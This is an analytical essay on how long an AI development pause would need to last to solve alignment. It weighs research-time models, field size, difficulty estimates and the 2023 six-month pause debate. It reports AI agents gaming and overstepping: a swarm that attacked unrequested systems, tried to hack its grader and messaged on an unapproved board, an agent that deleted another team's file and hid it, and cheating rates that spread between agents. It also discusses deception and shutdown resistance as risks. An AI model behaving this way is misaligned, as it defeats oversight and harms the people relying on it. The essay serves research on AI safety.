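# How long an AI development pause would need to last to solve alignment

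## What a pause is and what it would have to achieve

An AI development pause is a deliberate stop to making the most advanced AI systems more capable, whether or not existing systems stay in use. Most advocates want a pause to allow time for research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Their proposed pauses range from 14 days to several decades, partly because they disagree about how hard alignment is, what would count as solving it, and whether people or AI systems would do most of the alignment research.

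Small failures of alignment already happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the grader evaluating their performance. The larger worry is about superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the outcome to avoid "loss of control". In this outcome, AI agents deceive people, resist shutdown and gather power that neither their users nor their designers meant them to have, and people fail to correct this before such agents become the dominant actors on the planet.

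The question is urgent because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same. The economist Phil Trammell describes the simplest version in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the process was starting across the industry and that, if unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces.

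A slowdown is milder than a pause because capability keeps growing, but at a deliberately reduced rate. Amodei calls this pacing and says it does not mean halting model training.

Either measure can end on a set date or when a condition is met. An open letter in 2023 asked for six months, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has instead called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). A date is easy to check, but it can arrive before the research is finished. A condition ties the pause to progress in the research, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take, and somebody has to judge when developers have met the condition. Carlsmith's later essay,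 *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), separates "red-lighting", simply halting progress, from "green-lighting", approving further steps once they are safe enough. He expects green-lighting to be harder to arrange between countries, because evaluating one another's systems may mean sharing algorithms and other secrets.

### Three standards of success

A condition needs content, and "alignment is solved" has at least three meanings in this debate.

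The least demanding standard is a handoff, which requires only that people build AI trustworthy enough to take over safety research. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes this in detail. After the handoff, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside threats such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. Redwood would hand off to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme (secretly work against their developers). The systems would also need good judgement on messy, partly philosophical questions where no person can check the answer.

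The AI systems that take charge would not need to be perfect. In its essay, Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point good enough that each generation of AI makes the next one better aligned and wiser. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this exists, but much less confident about how easy it is to reach. Given a good start, it guesses that the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month of lead time before rivals catch up. That month begins at the handoff, after the work of making the first systems trustworthy, and Redwood says that more time for that work would be highly preferable to a rush. A pause under the handoff standard might therefore take months, or a year or two, with most of it spent before any AI takes charge.

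A stricter, single-system standard requires high confidence that one particular superintelligence is safe. Carlsmith defines success roughly as having avoided loss of control, built superintelligent agents, and become able to safely get those agents to use their main abilities on people's behalf. His definition requires only a "minimal superintelligence", one that only just counts as vastly better than human experts across the board. Developers could meet it without knowing how to make more capable systems safe or how to keep pace with reckless competitors, and somebody else's AI could still cause a catastrophe soon afterwards.

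Even so, this takes more research than a handoff does. Experts can compare the work of a roughly human-level system with their own, but they can't do that once the system is far better than they are at everything. The extra time might be short if trustworthy AI does the research, but years look more realistic if people do most of it. The AI Futures Project's target of 2040 is a delay of roughly that length.

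The most demanding standard is a mature theory that predicts how minds change as they grow more capable. Tests on an existing system show how it behaves now, but not whether its good behaviour would survive a large gain in ability. If dangerous changes appear only after the gain, the first test that reveals them may come too late. A theory would let researchers predict them beforehand. The nearest item in Carlsmith's catalogue is "safety at all scales", the ability to build even the most powerful possible agents safely, and he argues against making it the target. He thinks people would do better to reach a minimal superintelligence and get its help with the rest, and that if it cannot find a way to go further safely, people would not have found one either.

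That reply works only if people can be confident that the minimal superintelligence is safe without having the theory. Anyone who thinks they can't must rely on human researchers and expect a long pause. Redwood Research also mentions this option, "a multi-decade pause where humans work on alignment research", and considers it harder to bring about than a handoff.

The shortest and longest proposals are often estimates of different quantities. People who ask for a few months usually expect AI to continue the alignment research after the pause, while those who ask for decades usually doubt that it would be safe to let AI do that.

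### Required time and sustainable time

A pause would work only if its sustainable time exceeded the required time. Required time is the calendar time alignment research would need to reach a stated standard, which depends on who or what does the research. Sustainable time is how long a pause could last before its participants abandon it, others evade it, or technical change makes it ineffective.

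Carlsmith points out that even if AI systems do most or all of the research, it still matters how much time they have. He also gives a reason why a pause may not be sustainable for long. Governments can track large stocks of AI chips, which come from a very specific supply chain, but they have much more trouble monitoring research on algorithms. As algorithms improve, a hidden project could do more with any computing power outside the agreement, so countries that do not trust each other have more to fear.

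### How calendar time becomes research

A year of pause is worth as much as the research done in it. The simplest way to count is to multiply the number of researchers by the research speed-up, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the rate of research, and to add up the results year by year:

total research = (researchers × speed-up in year 1) + (researchers × speed-up in year 2) + …

A researcher-year is the work one person does in a year without help from AI. In a ten-year pause, 1,000 researchers without useful help from AI would produce 1,000 × 1 × 10 = 10,000 researcher-years. By this measure, the same researchers would produce as much in a two-year pause if AI systems multiplied their output by five (1,000 × 5 × 2 = 10,000).

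The speed-up also depends on when the pause begins. A pause stops AI from becoming more capable, so the speed-up would stay near its starting level, apart from whatever people gain by learning to use existing models better. Karthik Tadepalli, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), contrasts figures of 7 and about 1.3 for how much current AI speeds up researchers at leading companies. If either figure held for alignment research, 1,000 people would need 1.4 years or 7.7 years to produce the same 10,000 researcher-years. During a slowdown, the speed-up would keep rising. If it were 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, the same people would produce 15,000 researcher-years in four years, more than half of them in the last. This favours pausing late, but the most productive year is also the one in which AI is closest to being dangerous.

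The formula misleads because it treats all research as interchangeable. Some research takes serial time, which extra workers cannot shorten because each step depends on the result of the one before. Suppose those 10,000 researcher-years include a chain of four such steps, and each takes an unaided team one year of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. The chain takes eight years, which fits inside the ten-year programme.

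Whether the chain fits inside the two-year programme depends on what AI makes five times faster. If it speeds up everything, experiments included, the four steps take 1.6 years. If it speeds up only the thinking, each step takes 1.2 years and the chain takes 4.8. If it only lets each researcher run five projects side by side, the chain still takes eight years, and the programme ends with one of the four steps complete. Redwood Research suggests that AI systems about as able as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. Even if thinking were 30 times faster, the chain in this example would take a little over four years, nearly all of it spent waiting.

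Trammell's general argument about research on technology, including AI, also applies to alignment. Experiments have what he calls serial depth, meaning that some computations in any training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. Researchers must also coordinate, so a million of them help only if they can plan work that doesn't duplicate one another's, learn from each other's results and combine what they produce.

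AI researchers may be much better than people at working in parallel in some ways. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore allows for a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work at once. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Nobody has good measurements of how many AI researchers could usefully work in parallel.

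Serial time probably constrains the theory standard most. Many teams can study the behaviour of existing models at once, each taking a different model or kind of failure. But a theory tends to develop in sequence, because researchers often cannot pose the next question until somebody has found the right concept for the last one. A large speed-up could therefore make a handoff achievable in a short pause and still leave the theory far off.

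### When superintelligence would arrive without a pause

Several recent forecasts leave little time. Nikola Jurkovic, in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (November 2026), suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development, largely because the evaluation group METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. From the same evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), conclude that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than even odds that AI will be able to replace the research staff in 2027. Tadepalli objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research, and that getting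 from there to superintelligence may depend on things such as data from other fields. A panel of experts and practised forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute expects a much longer wait. Its median is 2050 for AI that surpasses the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost, as Lee reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). The panel answered in April and May 2026, months before METR's report. These forecasts can shift. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, had at one point moved its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The recent record favours the shorter forecasts, though. Benjamin Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), scored predictions against 18 months of progress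 and found nearly all of them too slow. The furthest behind were those of superforecasters, people with the best record on geopolitical questions.

The length of pause needed depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive, because the pause only has to make time for research that would not be finished by then. On Jurkovic's median estimate, 1,000 unaided researchers would complete little more than 1,000 researcher-years of work before that date, so a programme requiring 10,000 researcher-years would depend almost entirely on a pause. If superintelligence arrived in 2050, the same researchers could complete twice that much work without a pause.

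## How long problems of unknown difficulty take to solve

Alignment is hard to schedule because nobody knows how many researcher-years it needs, even to the nearest factor of ten. Any estimate of the required time has to start from that uncertainty and narrow it with whatever evidence there is, such as how long other hard problems took and how far alignment research has already come.

### A model that starts from ignorance

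In *Prioritising under uncertainty*, a lecture at Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) presented simple models of the chance that extra work will solve a problem of unknown difficulty. In the accompanying essay, he treats difficulty as the amount of work needed to solve the problem, with no partial solution before that point. He considers cases where nobody knows the order of magnitude of that amount, which roughly means that no tenfold range, such as 10,000 to 100,000 researcher-years, seems more than 30% likely to contain it.

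For such cases he suggests spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, up to some upper bound. The threshold is then as likely to lie between 10,000 and 100,000 researcher-years as between 100,000 and 1 million.

If people have already done an amount of work x without success, the threshold must lie somewhere between x and the bound, b. Multiplying the total work by k covers the part of the scale from x to kx. On a logarithmic scale that part has length ln k, and the whole remaining range has length ln(b/x), so:

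chance of success = ln k / ln(b/x)

Suppose that people have done 5,000 researcher-years of alignment research, that the bound is 5 million, and that 2,000 researchers continue working. One more year would raise the total to 7,000, or 1.4 times as much, and give about a 5% chance of a solution (ln 1.4 / ln 1,000). Ten years would multiply the total by 5 and give a 23% chance, and thirty years would multiply it by 13 and give 37%. If AI made each researcher ten times as productive, ten years would multiply the total by 41 and give 54%.

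In this example, each doubling of the total work adds ten percentage points to the chance of solving the problem, but with a fixed staff each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The chance reaches 10% after two and a half years, 20% after seven and a half, 30% after seventeen and a half, and 50% only after about 77. A longer pause always raises the chance, but each extra year adds less than the one before, so no particular length stands out as long enough.

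The results depend on the assumptions, as the table shows. Every row starts from 5,000 researcher-years of past work.

| Researchers | Upper bound (researcher-years) | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 10 years with tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 million | 5% | 23% | 37% | 54% |
| 2,000 | 500,000 | 7% | 35% | 56% | 81% |
| 2,000 | 50 million | 4% | 17% | 28% | 40% |
| 600 | 5 million | 2% | 11% | 22% | 37% |
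| 20,000 | 5 million | 23% | 54% | 69% | 87% |

Nobody has a good way to choose the bound. Someone who only wants AI trustworthy enough for a handoff might pick 500,000, and someone who wants a full theory might pick 50 million. For a ten-year pause with the tenfold speed-up, those two choices give 81% and 40%.

Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper bound. If both distributions give the same chance of success for the next researcher-year, the Pareto version of the main example gives a 21% chance of success within ten years instead of 23%. With the tenfold speed-up, the chance is 42% instead of 54%. The choice of distribution therefore matters little for a short pause but a good deal for a long or heavily automated one.

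Both curves probably overstate what a very short pause could do, because they allow for a solution at any moment, and people can often see that they aren't that close. Cotton-Barratt's example is fusion power, where nobody expects another $100 to solve the problem today. Both curves also assume that the problem has a solution. If there is a one-in-five chance that alignment is impossible, every figure in the table falls by a fifth.

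Two further assumptions are especially problematic for alignment. The calculation assumes that people will recognise success, but a badly aligned superintelligence might look the same as a well aligned one until it was too late. It also leaves out the time needed for steps that must be done in sequence, so the row with 20,000 researchers is probably too optimistic.

### How many people work on alignment

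In the best-known count of the field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety, which includes alignment, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for technical work in 2022 was 300. He fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the number of technical staff, which would bring it to a little over 700 by late 2026.

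McAleese looked through organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. He counted only teams that work on safety full time, which gave 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. One reader replied that DeepMind's team alone had more than 40. Another noticed that his figures for past years had risen between the two editions, and suggested that he might be undercounting by 50–100%. Broader definitions give much larger numbers. According to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks. The 2,000 in the worked example lies between McAleese's count and this broader one.

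If a pause lasts long enough to train new researchers, the field's growth matters more than its exact starting size. A field of 2,000 researchers that grew 21% a year would do about 55,000 researcher-years of work in a decade, compared with 20,000 without growth. That would raise the chance of success in the main example from 23% to 36%.

### Base rates from mathematics

Another approach is to ask how long comparable problems stayed open. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for the research group AI Impacts, does this for conjectures that the group found on Wikipedia in 2014 (the write-up doesn't say how many), with their status updated in 2020. Many were still open, and leaving those out would have made conjectures look easier to resolve than they are. Bergal therefore used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that counts the years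 an unsolved conjecture has been open so far without assuming when it will be solved.

The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that about half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after someone posed them. That gives a 6% chance of a proof in any given decade and 16% in thirty years, well below the 23% and 37% of the main example. On an exponential curve, the chance of a proof also doesn't depend on how long a conjecture has been open, so one that is a century old is as likely to be proved in the next ten years as one posed last week.

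Bergal cautions that the estimated half-life may be too short, because people may remember old conjectures better if somebody solved them, or too long, because hard conjectures may become famous for being hard. The last hundred years also contain few data points.

The comparison with alignment is loose as well. Bergal makes it for open theoretical problems in AI, so it applies more to a mature theory of alignment than to a handoff, where much of the work is engineering and testing. And nearly all the proofs in the sample came from small numbers of people working without AI. That has begun to change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes the announcement of an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, in the proof-checking language Lean. A half-life estimated from past proofs may therefore be far too long for a field in which AI does much of the research.

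### Olah's difficulty scale

Alignment researchers often discuss difficulty using a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Its scale has five labels, from easiest to hardest: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo is the American programme that landed people on the Moon. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Curves on the diagram illustrate how likely different groups think each level of difficulty is.

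In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Roger Dearnaley (2026) used rough figures from AI models to estimate how much work each label represents. For the steam engine, he counted only the work of making it safe, because early engines ran well enough but often exploded. That work took about 15,000–30,000 person-years over two centuries, most of it boiler inspection. Apollo and the rocketry that led up to it took about 3.5 million person-years, nearly all of them between 1958 and 1972. Researchers have spent only 3,000–6,000 person-years on P versus NP in 55 years, and Dearnaley guesses that solving it will take 6,000–60,000 in total, a range he admits is arbitrary.

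These figures imply pauses of very different lengths. If alignment took as much work as steam engine safety, 2,000 researchers starting from scratch without help from AI would need 8 to 15 years. If it took as much work as Apollo, they would need 1,750 years. A workforce the size of Apollo's, which a comment on McAleese's post puts at 400,000, would need about nine years.

On Dearnaley's numbers, P versus NP may need no more work than steam engine safety did, but it is hard because it requires new ideas that few people are equipped to look for. He concludes that past Apollo, the scale measures how far a problem depends on a conceptual breakthrough rather than how much work it takes. If alignment belongs there, hiring more people would shorten the research very little, and a pause would have to last until someone found the ideas.

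To place alignment on the scale, Dearnaley asked how mature the other fields were after a similar amount of work. He estimates that people have done between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of AI safety work since 2001, and takes about 10,000 as a middle value. Steam engine safety passed 10,000 person-years in the 1880s, when it was nearly finished, and he thinks alignment is far from finished. Rocketry passed 10,000 around 1950, when engineers were test-firing captured German missiles and a Moon landing seemed generations away. He thinks alignment is somewhat further along than that. He concludes that it is probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than Apollo.

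The range of estimates for past work also matters in Cotton-Barratt's model, because more work without success suggests a harder problem. With 2,000 researchers, a ten-year pause and an upper limit of 5 million researcher-years on the work needed, the chance of success is 26% if people have done 3,600 researcher-years so far and 11% if they have done 27,000.

Dearnaley then guesses that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% leaving out the laborious detail at the end. The field has put in 10,000 person-years so far, so taken at face value, his guess leaves 40,000–90,000 to go. That would take 2,000 people 20 to 45 years, or 4 to 9 years if AI made them five times as productive. Dearnaley himself expects that if the field keeps growing by about 20% a year, in five years it will have done two and a half times as much work as it has now, making alignment 25% or 50% done. Extending his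 calculation gives a finish in roughly 9 to 13 years. All of these estimates depend on the 10% figure, which he calls a gut feeling.

He is more confident in the weaker claim that alignment is less than 40% done, which would still count against short pauses. If it is right, the total work done on alignment has to reach at least two and a half times its present amount before success is possible. In the main example, 2,000 unaided researchers would then have no chance of success in the first three and a half years, and their chance after ten years would be 12% instead of 23%.

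Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gives a similar but less quantitative estimate in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. He says his view is close to the curve that Olah labelled "Anthropic", which Dearnaley describes as peaking between the steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near impossible. Someone with these beliefs can't sensibly plan around an average, because the main peak suggests a pause of years or decades, while at the second no pause is long enough.

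Hubinger has also put probabilities on particular ways alignment could go wrong. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that models would become catastrophically misaligned just from learning to predict text, and he has since lowered it to 1–5%. He gave a 10–15% chance that later training would bring out a misaligned character the model had picked up from its data. He gave the highest probability, 20–25%, to misalignment from training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, that reward a system for gathering money and influence. Probabilities that something will go badly wrong can't be converted into researcher-years, because a 25% risk might take a month or fifty years to fix.

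### OpenAI's four-year target

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. AXRP's podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The four years therefore had to cover both the work of making this first system trustworthy and the research it would then do.

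OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports that Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on it in total.

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power. The team's deadline would have been July 2027.

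Nobody carried out the plan, so this doesn't show that four years is too short. The original target isn't much evidence that four years is enough, though it shows that two leading researchers thought the goal worth attempting with a large budget. The episode better illustrates the risk of measuring progress in calendar time. Three and a half of the four years have passed, but the research planned for them mostly did not happen under that plan. A pause could also pass without much alignment research if companies stopped training larger models and then spent their researchers and chips on products.

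### What today's models can tell us

Some recent evidence suggests that a short pause may be enough. Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He also says that if alignment only means finding and training away misbehaviour that people can detect, it is at the easy end of Olah's scale, and he expects developers to manage it. In that case, they would need little extra time.

Dearnaley explains why the problem may have become easier. Researchers used to worry that they would have to write out human values by hand, and that an AI would get wrong whatever they left out. Language models learn those values from human writing and can answer subtle questions about them. The remaining problem is making an AI care about them, and Dearnaley thinks simple methods may work even on a very intelligent system. He compares these methods to the hormones that make people love their families,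 which affect even people who understand exactly how they work. Researchers can also practise on "model organisms", models they deliberately train to misbehave, before the stakes are high. Dearnaley says his estimate of the risk of catastrophe has fallen by at least half over the years.

Alignment also requires less work if nobody has to align a superintelligence in one step. Dearnaley argues that a sufficiently well aligned system would help people align it better, an idea similar to Redwood Research's "Basin of Good Deference". He says it is hard to know whether a system is inside the basin, because a system outside it would try to appear inside. He still expects the field to miss his five-year target and wants more time.

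Hubinger responds to the optimists that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. When he wrote in November 2025, people could still read a model's work and judge whether it had behaved well, which won't be possible once the work is too advanced for them to understand. The misaligned models that researchers had caught were also easy to catch, since they tended to write out their bad intentions in their reasoning. And developers had done little training on long real-world tasks, and such training is the danger that worries him most.

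His third point is already becoming outdated, because AI agents now work for much longer on their own. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the swarm of OpenAI agents Amodei described numbered roughly 1,200. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

Measured rates of cheating by AI agents vary enormously between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary they should have respected. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2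 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

An optimist could reasonably say that the best developers have nearly solved this problem and the others need only copy them, but the numbers are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Other tests also found cheating to be common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. All five models in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

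How often a model cheats can also depend heavily on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A low score for single agents may therefore be a poor guide to how thousands of them would behave together.

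Extrapolating such scores to the year in which cheating reaches zero isn't a reliable way to predict when alignment will be solved, because nobody knows how low the rate would have to be before a handoff was safe, or whether the same methods would work on a system that can tell when people are testing it. Cotton-Barratt points out that when a research question breaks up into smaller ones, one of them may account for nearly all the difficulty, so answering the others brings a solution hardly any closer. If the hard part of alignment is overseeing systems that people can't follow, a cheating rate of 0.8% on tasks that people can check could mean that the work is almost finished or has barely begun. High rates don't show that solving alignment will take long either, since some developers may have put less effort into a problem that others know how to fix.

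Better evidence would come from predictions that researchers make before they train a model. Hubinger wants a science of generalisation that could predict how a model will behave in untested situations from the way developers train it. Researchers could test these predictions on model organisms, where they know the right answer. If the predictions kept coming true as the models grew more capable, researchers would have some reason to trust them for systems that can no longer be checked, and a rough basis for judging how much work was left.

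## The six-month pause proposed in 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It was the first proposal for a pause to attract worldwide attention. The letter called on all AI developers to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The proposal was not based on an estimate of how much alignment work was left. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every major developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies couldn't arrange the pause quickly.

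The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) explained that companies could keep selling existing models and continue other AI research. The limit might apply to training runs above a set amount of computation, which most researchers considered a good proxy for how powerful a model would be. Very few developers would have had to stop, and Mowshowitz put the number at four or fewer in *On the FLI open letter* (2023).

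During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to redirect their research towards making existing models more reliable, easier to interpret and better aligned. Meanwhile, they would work with governments to create new regulators, track large computing clusters, establish liability for harm and provide public funding for safety research.

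The organisers knew that six months was too short for all this, and conceded in the FAQ that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They did not explain there or in the letter how they had chosen the figure. They did argue that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but this concerns how long a pause could be sustained, not how long it would need to last. The organisers mainly hoped that companies would use the break to start coordinating. Their precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

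More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom the institute had consulted on the text. Some of the early signatures were fake, because the letter leaked onto social media before the institute was ready to check names.

No pause followed. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the race between AI companies had, if anything, intensified. Musk told a conference in June 2023 that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to stop (Fortune, 2023). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, hadn't expected an immediate pause either. In Albergotti's interview *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023), he said that his main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and that he was delighted by the US Senate hearings that followed. The institute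 has since proposed conditions instead of a fixed length. In a September 2025 statement, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

### What six months would have bought

Even if every company had complied, the pause might have delayed AI very little. Mowshowitz pointed out that developers could have kept collecting data, refining GPT-4 and building tools around it. A successor trained six months late would then have been almost six months more advanced. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) adds that most people already expected companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run.

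The pause would also have allowed time for little alignment research. McAleese estimated that there were 300 technical safety researchers in 2022, who would do about 150 researcher-years of work in six months. In the main example of Cotton-Barratt's model, that much work gives a 0.4% chance of solving the problem. The call to redirect research could have mattered more. If another 3,000 AI researchers had switched to alignment and been useful from the first day, the chance would have been about 4%.

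Mowshowitz supported the letter anyway, because he thought the companies needed practice at cooperating. He compared the pause to the tests that outside evaluators had run on GPT-4 to see whether it was dangerous. He didn't think those tests would have prevented a catastrophe, but he saw them as practice for later tests that might. By the same reasoning, a pause in 2023 might have made it easier for the companies to pause together again years later.

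Few people thought six months was the right length. In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI. According to Alexander, the organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for a six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter requesting it. He describes the letter as a compromise between positions that people did hold.

### Yudkowsky's case for an indefinite halt

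Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to work on alignment, declined to sign. In TIME, he wrote that a six-month moratorium was better than none but far from enough. He argued that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it would not kill everyone, "could very reasonably take at least half that long".

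This estimate is weak because it uses the calendar time of one research field to predict another's, and for much of those 60 years there were few AI researchers and their computers were slow. If the field had stayed at 300 people, 30 years would have produced 9,000 researcher-years, which in the same model gives only a 15% chance of success.

Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that researchers could not learn from failure. Engineers normally do, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Researchers would therefore have to succeed on the first attempt that mattered, and he saw nothing in the field close to the rigour this would require. If he is right, setting a fixed end date for a pause is a mistake, because resuming before alignment was solved would be fatal however long the pause had lasted.

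Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the largest computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and cap the computation used in training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to bomb a data centre in a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war. He did not expect any of this to happen. He and his colleague Nate Soares have since developed the idea into a proposal for a halt lasting decades.

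### Belrose's case against pausing

Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, argued that a pause would make alignment harder. Her main reason was that alignment depends on researchers building a system, seeing how it misbehaves, correcting it and trying again. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she considered well aligned already, so she expected they would soon be studying problems they had mostly solved.

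As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, which she treated as a natural experiment. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose AI to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and experimented on toy systems. She thought most of this work failed and some did harm by leaving the field with misleading ideas. One example was the worry, which Dearnaley also considers outdated, that people would have to write out human values by hand. She expected a pause to bring back the same conditions, with nothing to expose plausible but false theories.

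Her opponents disputed the comparison. Researchers before 2020 didn't know what kind of system advanced AI would be, whereas during a pause they would have GPT-4 and could run as many experiments on it as they liked. The pause would have left existing models in use, and the letter called for more research on them. One participant suggested that GPT-4 alone could supply hundreds of doctoral theses. Another reply was that slower alignment research would matter less if capabilities had stopped advancing too. Alexander asked a few alignment researchers, who said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. These conversations are weak evidence, and he wanted a larger survey, but they are some evidence against the idea that the field had run out of things to study.

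Belrose clarified that she expected the quality of research to fall, not a literal return to pure theory. That is more plausible, but it depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. Researchers who had barely begun to study a model were unlikely to run out of things to learn from it in six months, but after ten or twenty years they might have. Her argument is therefore much stronger against Yudkowsky's proposal than against the letter.

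Belrose's worry about a "hardware overhang" also applies more to a long pause than to a six-month one. If chips keep improving while training stops, developers can make a sudden jump when the pause ends, which leaves less time to find and fix problems than gradual progress does. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, so it would rise by about 15% in six months and become 16 times as great in ten years. To avoid a sudden jump, a long pause would have to restrict chips as well or end very gradually.

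The underlying disagreement was about whether GPT-4's good behaviour was evidence about its goals. Several participants replied to Belrose that an AI trained to say nice things might still have different goals, and reveal them only once people had lost power over it. She thought this unlikely, and put the risk of catastrophe from technical failures of alignment at 1–2%. On that estimate, even a pause that completely solved alignment would lower the risk by only one or two percentage points, and its side effects could easily outweigh the benefit. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, so on his estimate a pause could reduce the risk by much more.

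### Pausing early or late

If better models make alignment research more productive, the best time to pause is just before AI becomes dangerous. Alexander calls this a "surgical pause". Its length would depend on lead time. If Western companies were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, they could stop for slightly less than two years and still finish ahead. A leading company could do this alone, though it would get more time if others joined.

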